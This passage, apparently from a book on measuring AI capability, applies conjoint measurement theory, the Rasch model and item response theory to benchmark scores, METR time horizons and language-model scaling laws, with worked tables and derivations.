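The available evidence suggests that model capabilities don't add like lengths. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the negative logarithm of coverage followed a power law in the number of attempts for a fixed training budget, but the exponent was steeper for models trained with more compute. Suppose the exponent is −0.4 for a weak model and −0.6 for a strong one, and one strong attempt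 gives the same coverage as ten weak ones. Four strong attempts then match 80 weak ones, instead of the 40 expected if capabilities added like lengths.

Predicting a model's score for more attempts than were run requires further assumptions. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that *n* attempts per problem do not determine coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) for more than *n* attempts, however many problems the benchmark has. For example, a model that scores 50 per cent with one attempt could score anywhere from 50 to 75 per cent with two. It scores 50 if it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and 75 if it has an even chance on every problem.

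### Choosing between two models at random

One way of combining models gives exactly linear results. Before each item, toss a biased coin that selects model A with probability *q* and model B otherwise. The expected accuracy is

*q* × accuracy(A) + (1 − *q*) × accuracy(B).

If model A scores 80 and model B scores 40, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average score of 60. Mixing a model with itself changes nothing, so this operation is averaging, not addition, but averaging can still support an interval scale. Narens and Luce cite expected utility theory, in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured the value of outcomes through choices between gambles. By analogy, a model C that scores 60 matches the mixture, so it would lie exactly halfway between A and B in capability.

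The conclusion doesn't follow, because the expected value of any number attached to the two models is linear in *q*. This is true of accuracy, squared accuracy and even numbers unrelated to capability, such as the length of the model's name. If we rank by average squared accuracy, the mixture gets 4,000 and C gets 3,600, so the mixture ranks above C instead of tying with it. Running the mixture on a benchmark cannot decide between these rankings, since it only reproduces the arithmetic of the chosen score. The linearity therefore represents only the expected number of correct answers, not an underlying capability.

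Gambles are different because a person has to choose between them, and people's choices sometimes violate the axioms. The equivalent for models would be a user's choice between model C and a coin toss between models A and B. We could observe that choice, but it would measure how much the user values the models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports capability in minutes and hours. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people needed:

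*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, β is a slope fitted separately for each model, and σ is the S-shaped function from the first section. The *time horizon* *h* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

Task durations add, so a 20-minute task followed by a 40-minute task takes a person an hour. The fitted curve gives a model's horizon in the same unit, so if one model's horizon is twice another's in minutes, it is also twice as long in hours. But what adds is human working time, and none of the operations above will, in general, turn two models with one-hour horizons into a system with a two-hour horizon. Dividing the work between the models doesn't achieve this either. Suppose a two-hour task consists of two one-hour parts, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The whole task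 succeeds 25 per cent of the time, whether one model does both parts or two equally good models do one each.

The ratio between two horizons also depends on the chosen success rate:

| | Slope β | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Model B | 2 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

A's horizon is 1.5 times B's at the 50 per cent threshold but 0.75 times B's at 80 per cent, so calling A "1.5 times as capable" would reflect the choice of threshold as much as the models. If all models had the same slope, the ratio would be the same at every threshold. Anyone with the task results can check whether this holds.

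### Temperature and density do not add either

A defender of capability scores can reply that the same tests would disqualify familiar physical quantities. Mixing two litres of water at 30 degrees leaves the temperature at 30 degrees, and two joined blocks of iron are no denser than one. Both cases violate positivity, yet physicists measure temperature and density.

Measurement doesn't require addition, but quantities that don't add, such as density, get their numbers from other regularities, and capability would need one too. Mass and volume both add, and their ratio, density, is the same for every piece of iron under the same conditions. Luce and Suppes describe such derived measurement as a search for an invariant property stated in terms of quantities that scientists can already measure. On HumanEval, the number of attempts by a weaker model that match one attempt by a stronger model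 is not such a constant, because it changes with the number of attempts. The ratio between two models' time horizons could be one, if models turn out to share a slope.

Temperatures combine differently from lengths. In an example from Narens and Luce, two gases mixed in fixed proportions reach a weighted average of their original temperatures. This operation satisfies *bisymmetry*, (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ (*c* ∘ *d*) ~ (*a* ∘ *c*) ∘ (*b* ∘ *d*), instead of associativity. It is still monotonic, so using a hotter gas never gives a cooler mixture. Merging networks by simple averaging also satisfies bisymmetry, because each of the four networks gets a quarter of the weight under either grouping. However, the vision networks appear to violate monotonicity.

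In 1860 Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation by counting *just noticeable differences*, the smallest changes in a stimulus that a person can reliably detect. He treated each one as an equal step in sensation. Luce and Suppes don't count this as representational measurement, because Fechner offered no empirical evidence that the steps were equal. Anyone who counts attempts, merged networks or units of compute as equal steps in capability needs the same kind of evidence. Conjoint measurement can be used to look for it without joining models.

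## Measurement without addition: conjoint measurement

Conjoint measurement uses only the order of the outcomes that two factors jointly produce. If that order has the right pattern, we can assign a number to each factor's contribution so that the contributions add. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits the idea to the economist Gérard Debreu (1960) and to Luce and Tukey (1964). Debreu relied on topological assumptions about continuity, while Luce and Tukey gave algebraic axioms. In a passage quoted in *Fundamental Measurement*, Luce and Tukey explain that the classical theory compares combinations of quantities of a single kind, such as rods joined to rods, while their own compares pairs with one quantity from each of two kinds.

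### How matches produce equal steps

*The Conjoint Measurement Problem* (Johnston, 1966) illustrates the idea with the loudness of tones. An experimenter has one dial for a tone's frequency and another for its intensity, and a listener says which of two tones is louder. Both dials start at 0. The experimenter turns the frequency dial until the tone is louder, marks that setting 1, and returns the dial to 0. The experimenter then turns up the intensity dial until the tone is as loud as it was with the frequency dial at 1, and marks that setting 1 too, so one step on either dial has the same effect on loudness.

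If the effects of the dials add, setting both to 1 should make the tone two units louder than at the start. The experimenter finds the setting on each dial that matches this loudness while the other dial is at 0, and marks it 2. Frequency 1 with intensity 2 and frequency 2 with intensity 1 should then both be three units above the start, so the two tones should sound equally loud. The procedure doesn't guarantee that they will, so the listener can refute additivity by judging one tone louder, without saying how much louder it is.

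For AI models, a step in item difficulty can serve as the unit. Suppose model A solves 20 per cent of a class of hard items and 40 per cent of an easier class. Model B solves 40 per cent of the hard class and 70 per cent of the easier one, and model C solves 70 per cent of the hard class. B does as well on the hard class as A does on the easier one, so the step from A to B exactly offsets the extra difficulty. The step from B to C offsets it too. If model and difficulty contribute additively, the three models are therefore equally spaced, even though their solve rates on the hard class are not. We can check this with other classes: if B's rate on algebra equals A's rate on arithmetic, then C's rate on algebra must equal B's rate on arithmetic.

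### The axioms and the theorem

The pair (*a*, *x*) stands for the result of model *a* on item class *x*, and ≽ means "has at least as high a success rate as".

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ≽ is transitive and complete | All the cells of the table form one ranking, ties allowed |
| Independence | If (*a*, *x*) ≽ (*b*, *x*), then (*a*, *y*) ≽ (*b*, *y*) for every *y*, and likewise for classes | The models have the same order on every class, and the classes have the same order for every model |
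| Double cancellation | If (*a*, *y*) ≽ (*b*, *x*) and (*b*, *z*) ≽ (*c*, *y*), then (*a*, *z*) ≽ (*c*, *x*) | Two comparisons between cells determine a third |
| Solvability | For any *a*, *x* and *y*, some *b* gives (*b*, *x*) ~ (*a*, *y*), and likewise for classes | A change of model can make up exactly for any change of class |
| Archimedean condition | No infinite standard sequence stays between two results | Enough equal steps pass any result |

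The ranking covers the whole table, so it must compare one model's result on one class with another model's result on a different class. Johnston points out that such comparisons aren't always possible. If several voters rank the same candidates, nobody can tell from their rankings whether one voter prefers a candidate more than another voter prefers a different one. Success rates can be compared across classes because they are numbers, although different rates of blind guessing can distort the comparison.

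Double cancellation follows from additivity. Suppose *f* gives each model a number, *g* gives each class a number, and the sums match the order of the success rates. Then the two premises say that

*f*(*a*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*x*) and *f*(*b*) + *g*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*c*) + *g*(*y*).

If we add these inequalities, *f*(*b*) and *g*(*y*) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving *f*(*a*) + *g*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*c*) + *g*(*x*), which is the conclusion.

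Luce and Tukey could derive independence, so they didn't list it as an axiom. If (*a*, *x*) ≽ (*b*, *x*), solvability supplies a model *c* with (*c*, *y*) ~ (*a*, *x*). Then (*a*, *x*) ≽ (*c*, *y*) and (*c*, *y*) ≽ (*b*, *x*), and double cancellation gives (*a*, *y*) ≽ (*b*, *y*). But as Johnston notes, solvability in this strong form makes the structure unbounded and can require an unmanageable number of levels. Later versions require a matching model only where one available model does too well and another not well enough. Even this weaker requirement fails on most leaderboards, which have gaps between models.

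The representation theorem says that if all the axioms hold, functions *f* and *g* exist such that

(*a*, *x*) ≽ (*b*, *y*) if and only if *f*(*a*) + *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*y*).

By the uniqueness theorem, any other suitable pair has the form *sf* + *k* and *sg* + *c*, with the same positive number *s* in both. The scales for models and classes therefore share a unit, but each has its own arbitrary zero. It would be meaningful to say that the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, but not that A is twice as capable as B.

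### A table that cannot be additive

Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, compare this problem to analysis of variance, a statistical method for separating the effects of two factors. Factors *interact* if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Conjoint measurement tests whether some order-preserving change of scale would remove the interaction. Suppose three models score 5, 10 and 20 per cent on one class, 10, 20 and 40 on a second, and 20, 40 and 80 on a third. The best model leads the worst by 15 points on the first class and by 60 on the third. But every model's score doubles from each class to the next, so taking logarithms removes the interaction entirely.

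No such rescaling exists for this table:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .10 | .40 | .45 |
| Model B | .35 | .50 | .70 |
| Model C | .55 | .65 | .80 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column from top to bottom, so independence holds. A's .40 on class 2 exceeds B's .35 on class 1, and B's .70 on class 3 exceeds C's .65 on class 2. Double cancellation then requires A's rate on class 3 to be at least as high as C's rate on class 1, but A's rate is .45 and C's is .55, so the condition fails. Any order-preserving rescaling keeps all three comparisons, so none can make the table additive.

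Changing A's rate on class 3 from .45 to .60 repairs the table. If we give the models the numbers 0, 2 and 6 and the classes 0, 3 and 8, the nine sums have the same order as the nine rates:

| | Class 1 (0) | Class 2 (3) | Class 3 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0) | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Model B (2) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Model C (6) | 6 | 9 | 14 |

The repaired table also shows which gaps are larger. A does better on class 2 than B does on class 1, so the step from class 1 to class 2 is larger than the step from A to B. C does better on class 1 than B does on class 2, so the step from B to C is larger than the step from class 1 to class 2. B is therefore closer to A than to C. The raw rates on class 1 suggest the opposite, since B leads A by 25 points and trails C by 20.

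### What a finite table can establish

A real table has finitely many models and items, so nobody can check solvability or the Archimedean condition directly. In 1964 Dana Scott found conditions that make both unnecessary for finite tables. They concern lists of comparisons of the form (*a*, *x*) ≽ (*b*, *y*) in which each model and each class appears as often on the left as on the right. If additive numbers exist, the two sides have the same total, so none of the comparisons can be strict. Scott proved that, conversely, additive numbers exist if no such list contains a strict comparison. Double cancellation covers certain lists of three comparisons, and larger tables require longer lists. A computer can check all the lists at once by using linear programming to search for numbers that satisfy every inequality.

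Without solvability, however, the numbers are less tightly constrained. The models in the repaired table could instead have the numbers 0, 2 and 8, with 0, 4 and 11 for the classes. C's lead over B would then be three times B's lead over A, rather than twice as in the first solution. The table shows which gap is larger but not by how much. Adding models and classes narrows the range of possible numbers, and *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite structure fixes them completely, up to the choice of unit and zeros.

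A small table can also easily pass by chance. The nine rates in a three-by-three table, if all different, can be ordered in 42 ways that keep every row and column in sequence, and 36 of those orders are additive. If all 42 were equally likely, a table without any additive structure would still pass six times in seven. Larger tables are harder to pass by chance because every choice of three models and three classes gives another test. A table of ten models and ten classes has 14,400 such tests.

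### Testing noisy data

Chance can create apparent violations as well as hide real ones. Two of the three comparisons in the failing table depend on gaps of 5 percentage points. Every cell would need about 750 independent attempts for each of those gaps to reach two standard errors. With 100 attempts per cell, even the 10-point gap that contradicts the axiom is only about 1.4 standard errors.

Counting violations in the raw rates is therefore a poor test, and George Karabatsos proposed a better one in 2001. Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke (2016) describe it in *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*. Each person usually answers each item of a human test only once, so the tester first sorts people into groups, typically by total score, and records in a table the share of each group that solves each item. A program then estimates the true probability behind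 each cell, considering only tables of probabilities that satisfy the chosen axioms. It updates one cell at a time by proposing a value within the limits set by the other cells, and is more likely to accept a value that fits the observed count well. After many rounds, the tester has a range of plausible probabilities for each cell, and observed rates outside these ranges are evidence against the axioms.

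A tester can run each AI model on the same item many times, without grouping the models by total score. There may still be very many conditions to check. Heene and colleagues used tables of 3 groups and 30 items, each of which contains 4,060 checks of double cancellation. They checked only independence, because they were looking for tests that mix several abilities and expected such tests to violate independence already.

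Education researchers have a practical reason to test the axioms. *Value-added assessment*, which judges teachers and schools by their students' gains, assumes that equal gains represent equal amounts of learning wherever a student starts. Ballou (2012), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, points out that test scores have this property only if students and items form an additive conjoint structure, which is difficult to confirm. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved the Bayesian test, evaluated it in simulations and applied it to a reading test whose designers wanted equal intervals. Domingue's 2012 dissertation, under the same title, found that using the Rasch model, which assumes additivity, on certain data that don't fit it makes the ability estimates more compressed at the lower end. In two simulations of how schools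 use test data, though, these distortions had only small effects.

Results on human tests are mixed. Perline and colleagues found considerable violations of the axioms in a questionnaire about convicts' parole but not in intelligence tests of Danish troops. In 2011 Andrew Kyngdon applied Karabatsos's method to reading items. The data satisfied the cancellation axioms only after he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the items' published difficulties. Heene and colleagues report that response rates have violated the axioms in studies where the Rasch model may still fit.

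The amount of data matters too. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* tested Domingue's method on simulated responses. With 250 test-takers the method often missed violations, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. Public tables of open models contain thousands of entries, many of them for closely related models. Comparisons of frontier models include far fewer models, so they would depend on repeated attempts.

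### Why benchmark averages are poor data for the test

Benchmark averages can violate independence even if every item behaves additively. Suppose a model's chance on each item is σ(ability − difficulty), the S-shaped curve from the first section. One class contains only items of difficulty 0, and another contains equal numbers of items at −3 and 3. A model with ability −1 scores 27 per cent on the uniform class and 45 per cent on the mixed one, while a model with ability 1 scores 73 per cent and 55 per cent. The order of the two classes therefore depends on the model's ability, which independence rules out. To avoid this, a tester should use single items or classes of uniform difficulty.

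The abler model does better on every item and therefore on every average, so mixing items cannot reverse the order of two models. Yet in Anthropic's table of seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and trails it on FrontierSWE. Independence requires the models to have the same order on every benchmark. Unless such reversals are due to luck or differences in testing, the table violates independence, and there is no need to check double cancellation.

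Saturated benchmarks cause a different problem. If two models solve every easy item, they tie on those items, and any difference between them on harder items violates independence. But the tie may only mean that the easy items cannot distinguish the models, so item classes with scores near 0 or 100 per cent are unsuitable for testing independence.

### Precision, recall and the F-score

C. J. van Rijsbergen, who objected that retrieval effectiveness had no empirical ordering, also used conjoint measurement to construct a measure of it. He published the argument in 1974 and repeated it in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his information retrieval textbook. The two factors are precision (how much of what a search returns is relevant) and recall (how much of what is relevant it returns), and the outcome is the search's effectiveness.

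Van Rijsbergen assumes a weak order over pairs of precision and recall values. He also assumes independence, so that, for example, if higher precision makes a search more effective at one level of recall, it must do so at every other level. He replaces double cancellation with the *Thomsen condition*, which has the same form but covers only pairs that are equally effective. He adds a restricted form of solvability, the Archimedean condition, and the requirement that precision and recall each affect effectiveness. The representation theorem then guarantees that effectiveness depends on the sum of a term for precision and a term for recall.

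The theorem leaves the form of these terms open, so van Rijsbergen chooses them by considering the user. He assumes diminishing returns: someone who would give up a unit of precision for a unit of recall may refuse to make the same trade again. He also wants a parameter for the relative importance of recall. With *P* for precision, *R* for recall and a weight α between 0 and 1, he arrives at

*E* = 1 − 1/(α/*P* + (1 − α)/*R*).

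Lower values of *E* are better. With equal weights, 1 − *E* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which machine-learning researchers call the F1 score.

The geometric mean satisfies these conditions too, because the logarithms of precision and recall add and returns to each still diminish. But it can rank searches differently from the harmonic mean. A search with precision .9 and recall .3 has a harmonic mean of .45 and a geometric mean of about .52. A search with .5 for both scores .5 on either mean, so it ranks above the first search by the harmonic mean and below it by the geometric mean.

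Van Rijsbergen acknowledges that his framework doesn't lead to a unique measure, that he postulates the ordering instead of observing it, and that anyone may challenge the properties he assigns to it. His axioms describe a coherent way to value searches, but they are not evidence that users value searches that way. Researchers could look for such evidence by asking users to choose between searches that differ in precision and recall, and checking whether their choices satisfy double cancellation.

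### Scaling laws as conjoint structures

Scaling laws for language models also combine two factors, and here the outcome is something researchers observe. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

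to models with different numbers of parameters *N* and different amounts of training data *D*, which they counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The other letters are constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. With their published constants, the formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
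|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.69 | 2.39 | 2.22 |
| 10 billion | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.03 |
| 100 billion | 2.41 | 2.11 | 1.94 |

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.19 in every column, so the losses themselves are additive. The earlier formula of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, raises a sum to a power:

*L* = [(*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>α<sub>*N*</sub>/α<sub>*D*</sub></sup> + *D*<sub>c</sub>/*D*]<sup>α<sub>*D*</sub></sup>.

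In this formula, the reduction in loss from a larger model depends on the amount of data. Both formulas nevertheless have the form *L* = *F*(*u*(*N*) + *v*(*D*)), where *F* is an increasing function. That is enough for double cancellation. Suppose that

*L*(*N*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ *L*(*N*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub>) and *L*(*N*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>3</sub>) ≥ *L*(*N*<sub>3</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub>).

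Because *F* is increasing, the sums inside it have the same order:

*u*(*N*<sub>1</sub>) + *v*(*D*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ *u*(*N*<sub>2</sub>) + *v*(*D*<sub>1</sub>) and *u*(*N*<sub>2</sub>) + *v*(*D*<sub>3</sub>) ≥ *u*(*N*<sub>3</sub>) + *v*(*D*<sub>2</sub>).

Adding them and cancelling *u*(*N*<sub>2</sub>) and *v*(*D*<sub>2</sub>) gives *u*(*N*<sub>1</sub>) + *v*(*D*<sub>3</sub>) ≥ *u*(*N*<sub>3</sub>) + *v*(*D*<sub>1</sub>). Applying *F* again gives *L*(*N*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>3</sub>) ≥ *L*(*N*<sub>3</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub>).

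Finding that the benefit of size varies with the amount of data would therefore refute Hoffmann's formula but not additivity, since a change of scale might still remove the interaction. A violation of double cancellation too large to be noise would refute both formulas, whatever their constants. The ranking of losses can also help to choose between the formulas. The parameter term falls as the 0.34 power of *N* in Hoffmann's formula and as roughly the 0.74 power in Kaplan's. Changing the unit and zero point cannot turn one term into the other, so by the uniqueness theorem the two formulas cannot both match a sufficiently detailed ranking.

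*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) later refitted Hoffmann's formula to data reconstructed from one of the original figures and got different constants. Both fits assume additivity, so neither tests it. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) studied models whose parameters were rounded to fewer bits after training. Rounding raises the loss less for larger models and more for models trained on more data, and eventually extra data makes the rounded model worse. Extra data could then raise the loss of a small rounded model while lowering that of a large one, which would violate independence. The additive form may therefore fail for the rounded models that people use, even if it holds for the originals.

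An additive law for loss, even a perfect one, would measure only how much parameters and data each contribute to predicting a particular kind of text under one training recipe. It would not measure capability, because two models trained on different data could reach the same loss on that text while one is better at mathematics and the other at translation.

If success on a task depended only on loss and rose whenever loss fell, success rates on that task would satisfy double cancellation in parameters and data too, because the axiom uses only order. This would be true whether success rose steadily as loss fell or jumped at one point, so it would not show that equal reductions in loss are equal gains in capability. An interval scale of capability requires double cancellation to hold in a table with models as rows and items as columns.

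## The Rasch model and whether it fits model-by-item data

One widely used formula for test results guarantees double cancellation. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960 for human tests. The *Rasch model* gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*, and the chance *p* of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = σ(θ − *b*), or equivalently ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*.

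The Rasch model applies the curve from the first section, with a slope of 1, to single items. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e (about 2.72). All items have the same S-shaped curve, and difficulty only shifts it left or right. Like Mokken's statistical models, the Rasch model also assumes local independence. It belongs to *item response theory*, the family of statistical models that relate ability and the properties of items to the chance of success.

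### Why the total score is enough

Suppose an AI model attempts two items, with difficulties 0 and 1, and solves exactly one. Under the Rasch model, solving only the easy item is e times as likely as solving only the hard one, whatever the AI model's ability. The solved item is therefore the easy one 73 per cent of the time. Once we know the total score, we learn nothing more about ability from which item was solved, even if it was the hard one.

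The same holds for longer tests. If a model solves *S* of *n* items, the probability of its exact pattern of answers is

e<sup>θ*S* − *B*</sup> / [(1 + e<sup>θ − *b*<sub>1</sub></sup>) × … × (1 + e<sup>θ − *b*<sub>*n*</sub></sup>)],

where *B* is the sum of the difficulties of the solved items. Two patterns with the same total have the same θ*S* and the same denominator, so their relative probability depends only on the difficulties. Statisticians call the total a *sufficient statistic*, because it contains all the information about θ in the answers. Truong and Koyejo conclude that total scores are justified only if the Rasch model holds. That is right if the total must leave nothing out, but Mokken's weaker assumptions are enough for ranking models. Even a sufficient total doesn't rise in equal steps with ability, because the curve still flattens near both ends.

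### Comparing models on different items

When models A and B attempt the same item, the difference between their log-odds is

(θ<sub>A</sub> − *b*) − (θ<sub>B</sub> − *b*) = θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>.

The difficulty cancels, so every item gives the same comparison. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity*. Truong and Koyejo consider it his main contribution, because the formula had appeared earlier.

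Anyone with a model-by-item matrix can check one consequence of the Rasch model by comparing two AI models, A and B. Among the items that only one of them solved, the odds that A solved the item should be e<sup>θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub></sup>, however hard the items are. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each such item counted as a win for the model that solved it. If A solved 73 per cent of these items in the easy half of a benchmark, it should also have solved 73 per cent of them in the hard half, apart from sampling error.

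Specific objectivity also makes it possible to compare models that took different items, once the items' difficulties are known. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* by drawing 50 hard and 50 easy subsets of 100 questions from each of their datasets. The Rasch estimates from the subsets were close to a model's ability on the full dataset, while the average scores were often far from it.

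### Probability as the outcome of a conjoint structure

The log-odds of success are the sum of one term for the model, θ, and one for the item, −*b*. Log-odds increase with probability, so the probabilities in a table have the same order as these sums. They therefore satisfy independence and double cancellation.

Perline and colleagues presented the Rasch model as a practical form of additive conjoint measurement. Conjoint measurement allows any order-preserving rescaling, whereas the Rasch model fixes the log-odds transformation in advance. A similar model that uses the normal curve instead is equally additive. The Rasch model differs from it because the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability.

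Perline and colleagues needed this property because people cannot attempt the same question repeatedly as if for the first time. The researchers grouped people by total score instead, but acknowledged that only the Rasch model justifies this grouping. Testing additivity on a table of these groups therefore assumes part of what is being tested.

Their parole data show that a good overall fit can hide a problem. For 490 released convicts and nine items, they compared the Rasch estimates of ability with those from a program that searched for the best additive rescaling of any shape. The two sets of estimates correlated at .997, and the overall fit was closer than chance variation should allow. But the difficulties of six items differed between low-scoring and high-scoring groups, which contradicts the Rasch model.

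In 2008 Andrew Kyngdon objected that the Rasch model isn't representational measurement, because it doesn't start from a genuine empirical relational structure. Denny Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten replied in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*. They agreed that fitting the Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint representation, but argued that it could. In their view, whether it does depends on what one accepts as an empirical relational structure, which is an unsettled philosophical question.

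Kyngdon's objection has less force for AI models, because a tester can run the same model on the same item a thousand times and observe its success rate. But Truong and Koyejo note that models often answer deterministically at the lowest randomness setting. Each success rate is then 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite, so "probability" has to mean something else, such as the share of items of a given difficulty that the model solves. A conjoint test would then need classes of equally difficult items, defined without using the results under test.

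### The Rasch paradox

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that the Rasch model gets its intervals from random error. He gave this name to the problem in 2008, but the argument already appears in a reply to critics, Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*. Suppose that on each attempt a model's ability is raised or lowered by a random error, and that it solves the item if the result is at least as high as the difficulty. If the errors follow a logistic distribution with spread *s*, the chance of success is σ((θ − *b*)/*s*). With a spread of 1, this is the Rasch model. Here is what happens as the error shrinks:

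| Spread of the error | Success rate one unit above the difficulty | Success rate two units above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | over 99.9999% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If responses contained no error, each answer would show only whether the AI model's ability reaches the item's difficulty. The response matrix would then be a Guttman scale, which supports only an ordering. The evidence for intervals therefore depends on error, whereas in physical measurement less error gives better information about a quantity.

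Michell concludes that the intervals come from the assumed shape of the error, which is what psychometricians know least about. For example, suppose three models solve an item 50, 73 and 88 per cent of the time. If the errors are logistic, the models are equally spaced in ability. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the second gap is three quarters the size of the first.

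Critics have denied that this is a defect. Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh had argued in *Why psychometrics is not pathological* that item response theory uses probabilities because it has to deal with measurement error. Sijtsma and Emons (2013) argued in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox* that the debate confuses the formal properties of statistical models with ideas about how people answer and with the data they produce. They say the paradox disappears once these are kept apart. Michell (2014) maintained in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* that the paradox is genuine.

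Measurement can go beyond order even when every answer is error-free. Each comparison between rods was an error-free yes or no, and the numbers came from laying rods end to end. A Guttman scale has no such operation, but answers with error give success rates instead, which can be compared across models and items and can violate the conjoint axioms. Michell allowed for this in 2004, writing that an unknown error shape leaves only order unless the cancellation conditions hold. If they hold in a sufficiently detailed table, the error shape is no longer a free choice, because by the uniqueness theorem the logistic and Gumbel curves cannot both make the same table additive. The paradox is therefore a good argument against treating the assumed curve as evidence, but not against a successful test of cancellation.

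The unit of ability still depends on the amount of error. If every model's error halved, every gap in ability would double relative to that error. A worse problem arises if some models have more error than others, because their curves then have different slopes. One model may do better than another on easy items and worse on hard ones, which violates independence. METR allows for such differences by fitting a separate slope to each model's time-horizon curve.

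### Items with their own slopes

Many researchers instead give each item its own slope *a*, called its *discrimination*. This is the *two-parameter model*:

*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

A steep item separates models just above its difficulty from those just below it, while success on a flat item rises slowly over a wide range of ability. When slopes differ, the order of difficulty can depend on the model:

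| | Item 1 (slope 0.5, difficulty 0) | Item 2 (slope 2, difficulty 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability −1 | .38 | .05 |
| Model with ability 2 | .73 | .95 |

Item 1 is easier than item 2 for the weak model but harder than item 2 for the strong one. This violates independence, so no rescaling can make the table additive. The models can still be ordered, because the strong one does better on both items.

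The total score is no longer a sufficient statistic for ability either. Each solved item now counts in proportion to its slope, so item 2 counts four times as much as item 1. On a test with several items like item 1 and one like item 2, a model that solves only item 2 has a weighted total of 2. A model that solves only three items like item 1 has a weighted total of 1.5, so it gets a lower ability estimate despite three times as many correct answers. As Jo and Wilson stress, ability in this framework is a parameter of a particular statistical model, not the observed accuracy.

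Some interval information remains. The difference in log-odds between two models is *a*(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>), which varies from item to item, but the ratio of two such differences is the same on every item, so the gap between A and B could still be twice the gap between B and C. But this depends on the logistic curve being right, since additivity can no longer support it.

A *three-parameter model* adds a chance of guessing correctly, and this alone can break independence. For example, a true-or-false item might have difficulty 2 and an open-ended item difficulty 0, both with a slope of 1. An AI model with ability −2 gets the true-or-false item right about 51 per cent of the time and the open-ended item 12 per cent, while one with ability 2 gets 75 and 88 per cent, so the order of the items reverses. Benchmarks that mix question formats can therefore violate the axioms even if knowledge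 is additive.

Followers of Rasch remove items whose slopes differ from the rest, because they think such items don't measure the same thing. Other psychometricians keep these items and estimate their slopes, because they want a statistical model that describes the data. Truong and Koyejo take a middle position. They would test whether the Rasch model fits and use it where it does. Removing items can preserve additivity, but it can also produce it artificially, just as deleting items can produce a Guttman scale.

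### Fits to AI benchmarks

In the *Conclusion* of their textbook, Truong and Koyejo write that the Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well. They argue this from the form of the data, which are right-or-wrong answers to items of varying difficulty, but give no fit statistic there. In the same chapter, they propose comparing the two statistical models on leaderboard data as a student project.

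Several groups have published fits to AI benchmark data. Truong and colleagues used the Rasch model. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated score that places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

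| Fit | Abilities per model | Slopes | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | One | Equal | 172 models, 217,268 questions in 22 datasets | AUC of .83 on withheld answers |
| Truong and colleagues | One for each dataset | Equal | The same | AUC of .87 on withheld answers |
| Ai2 | Two | One for each ability on each question | 100 models, over 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks | 79% of withheld answers predicted correctly |
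| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | One | One for each benchmark | 179 models, 38 benchmarks, 1,324 scores | Average *R*² of .71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores |

The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives .5. *R*² is the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for.

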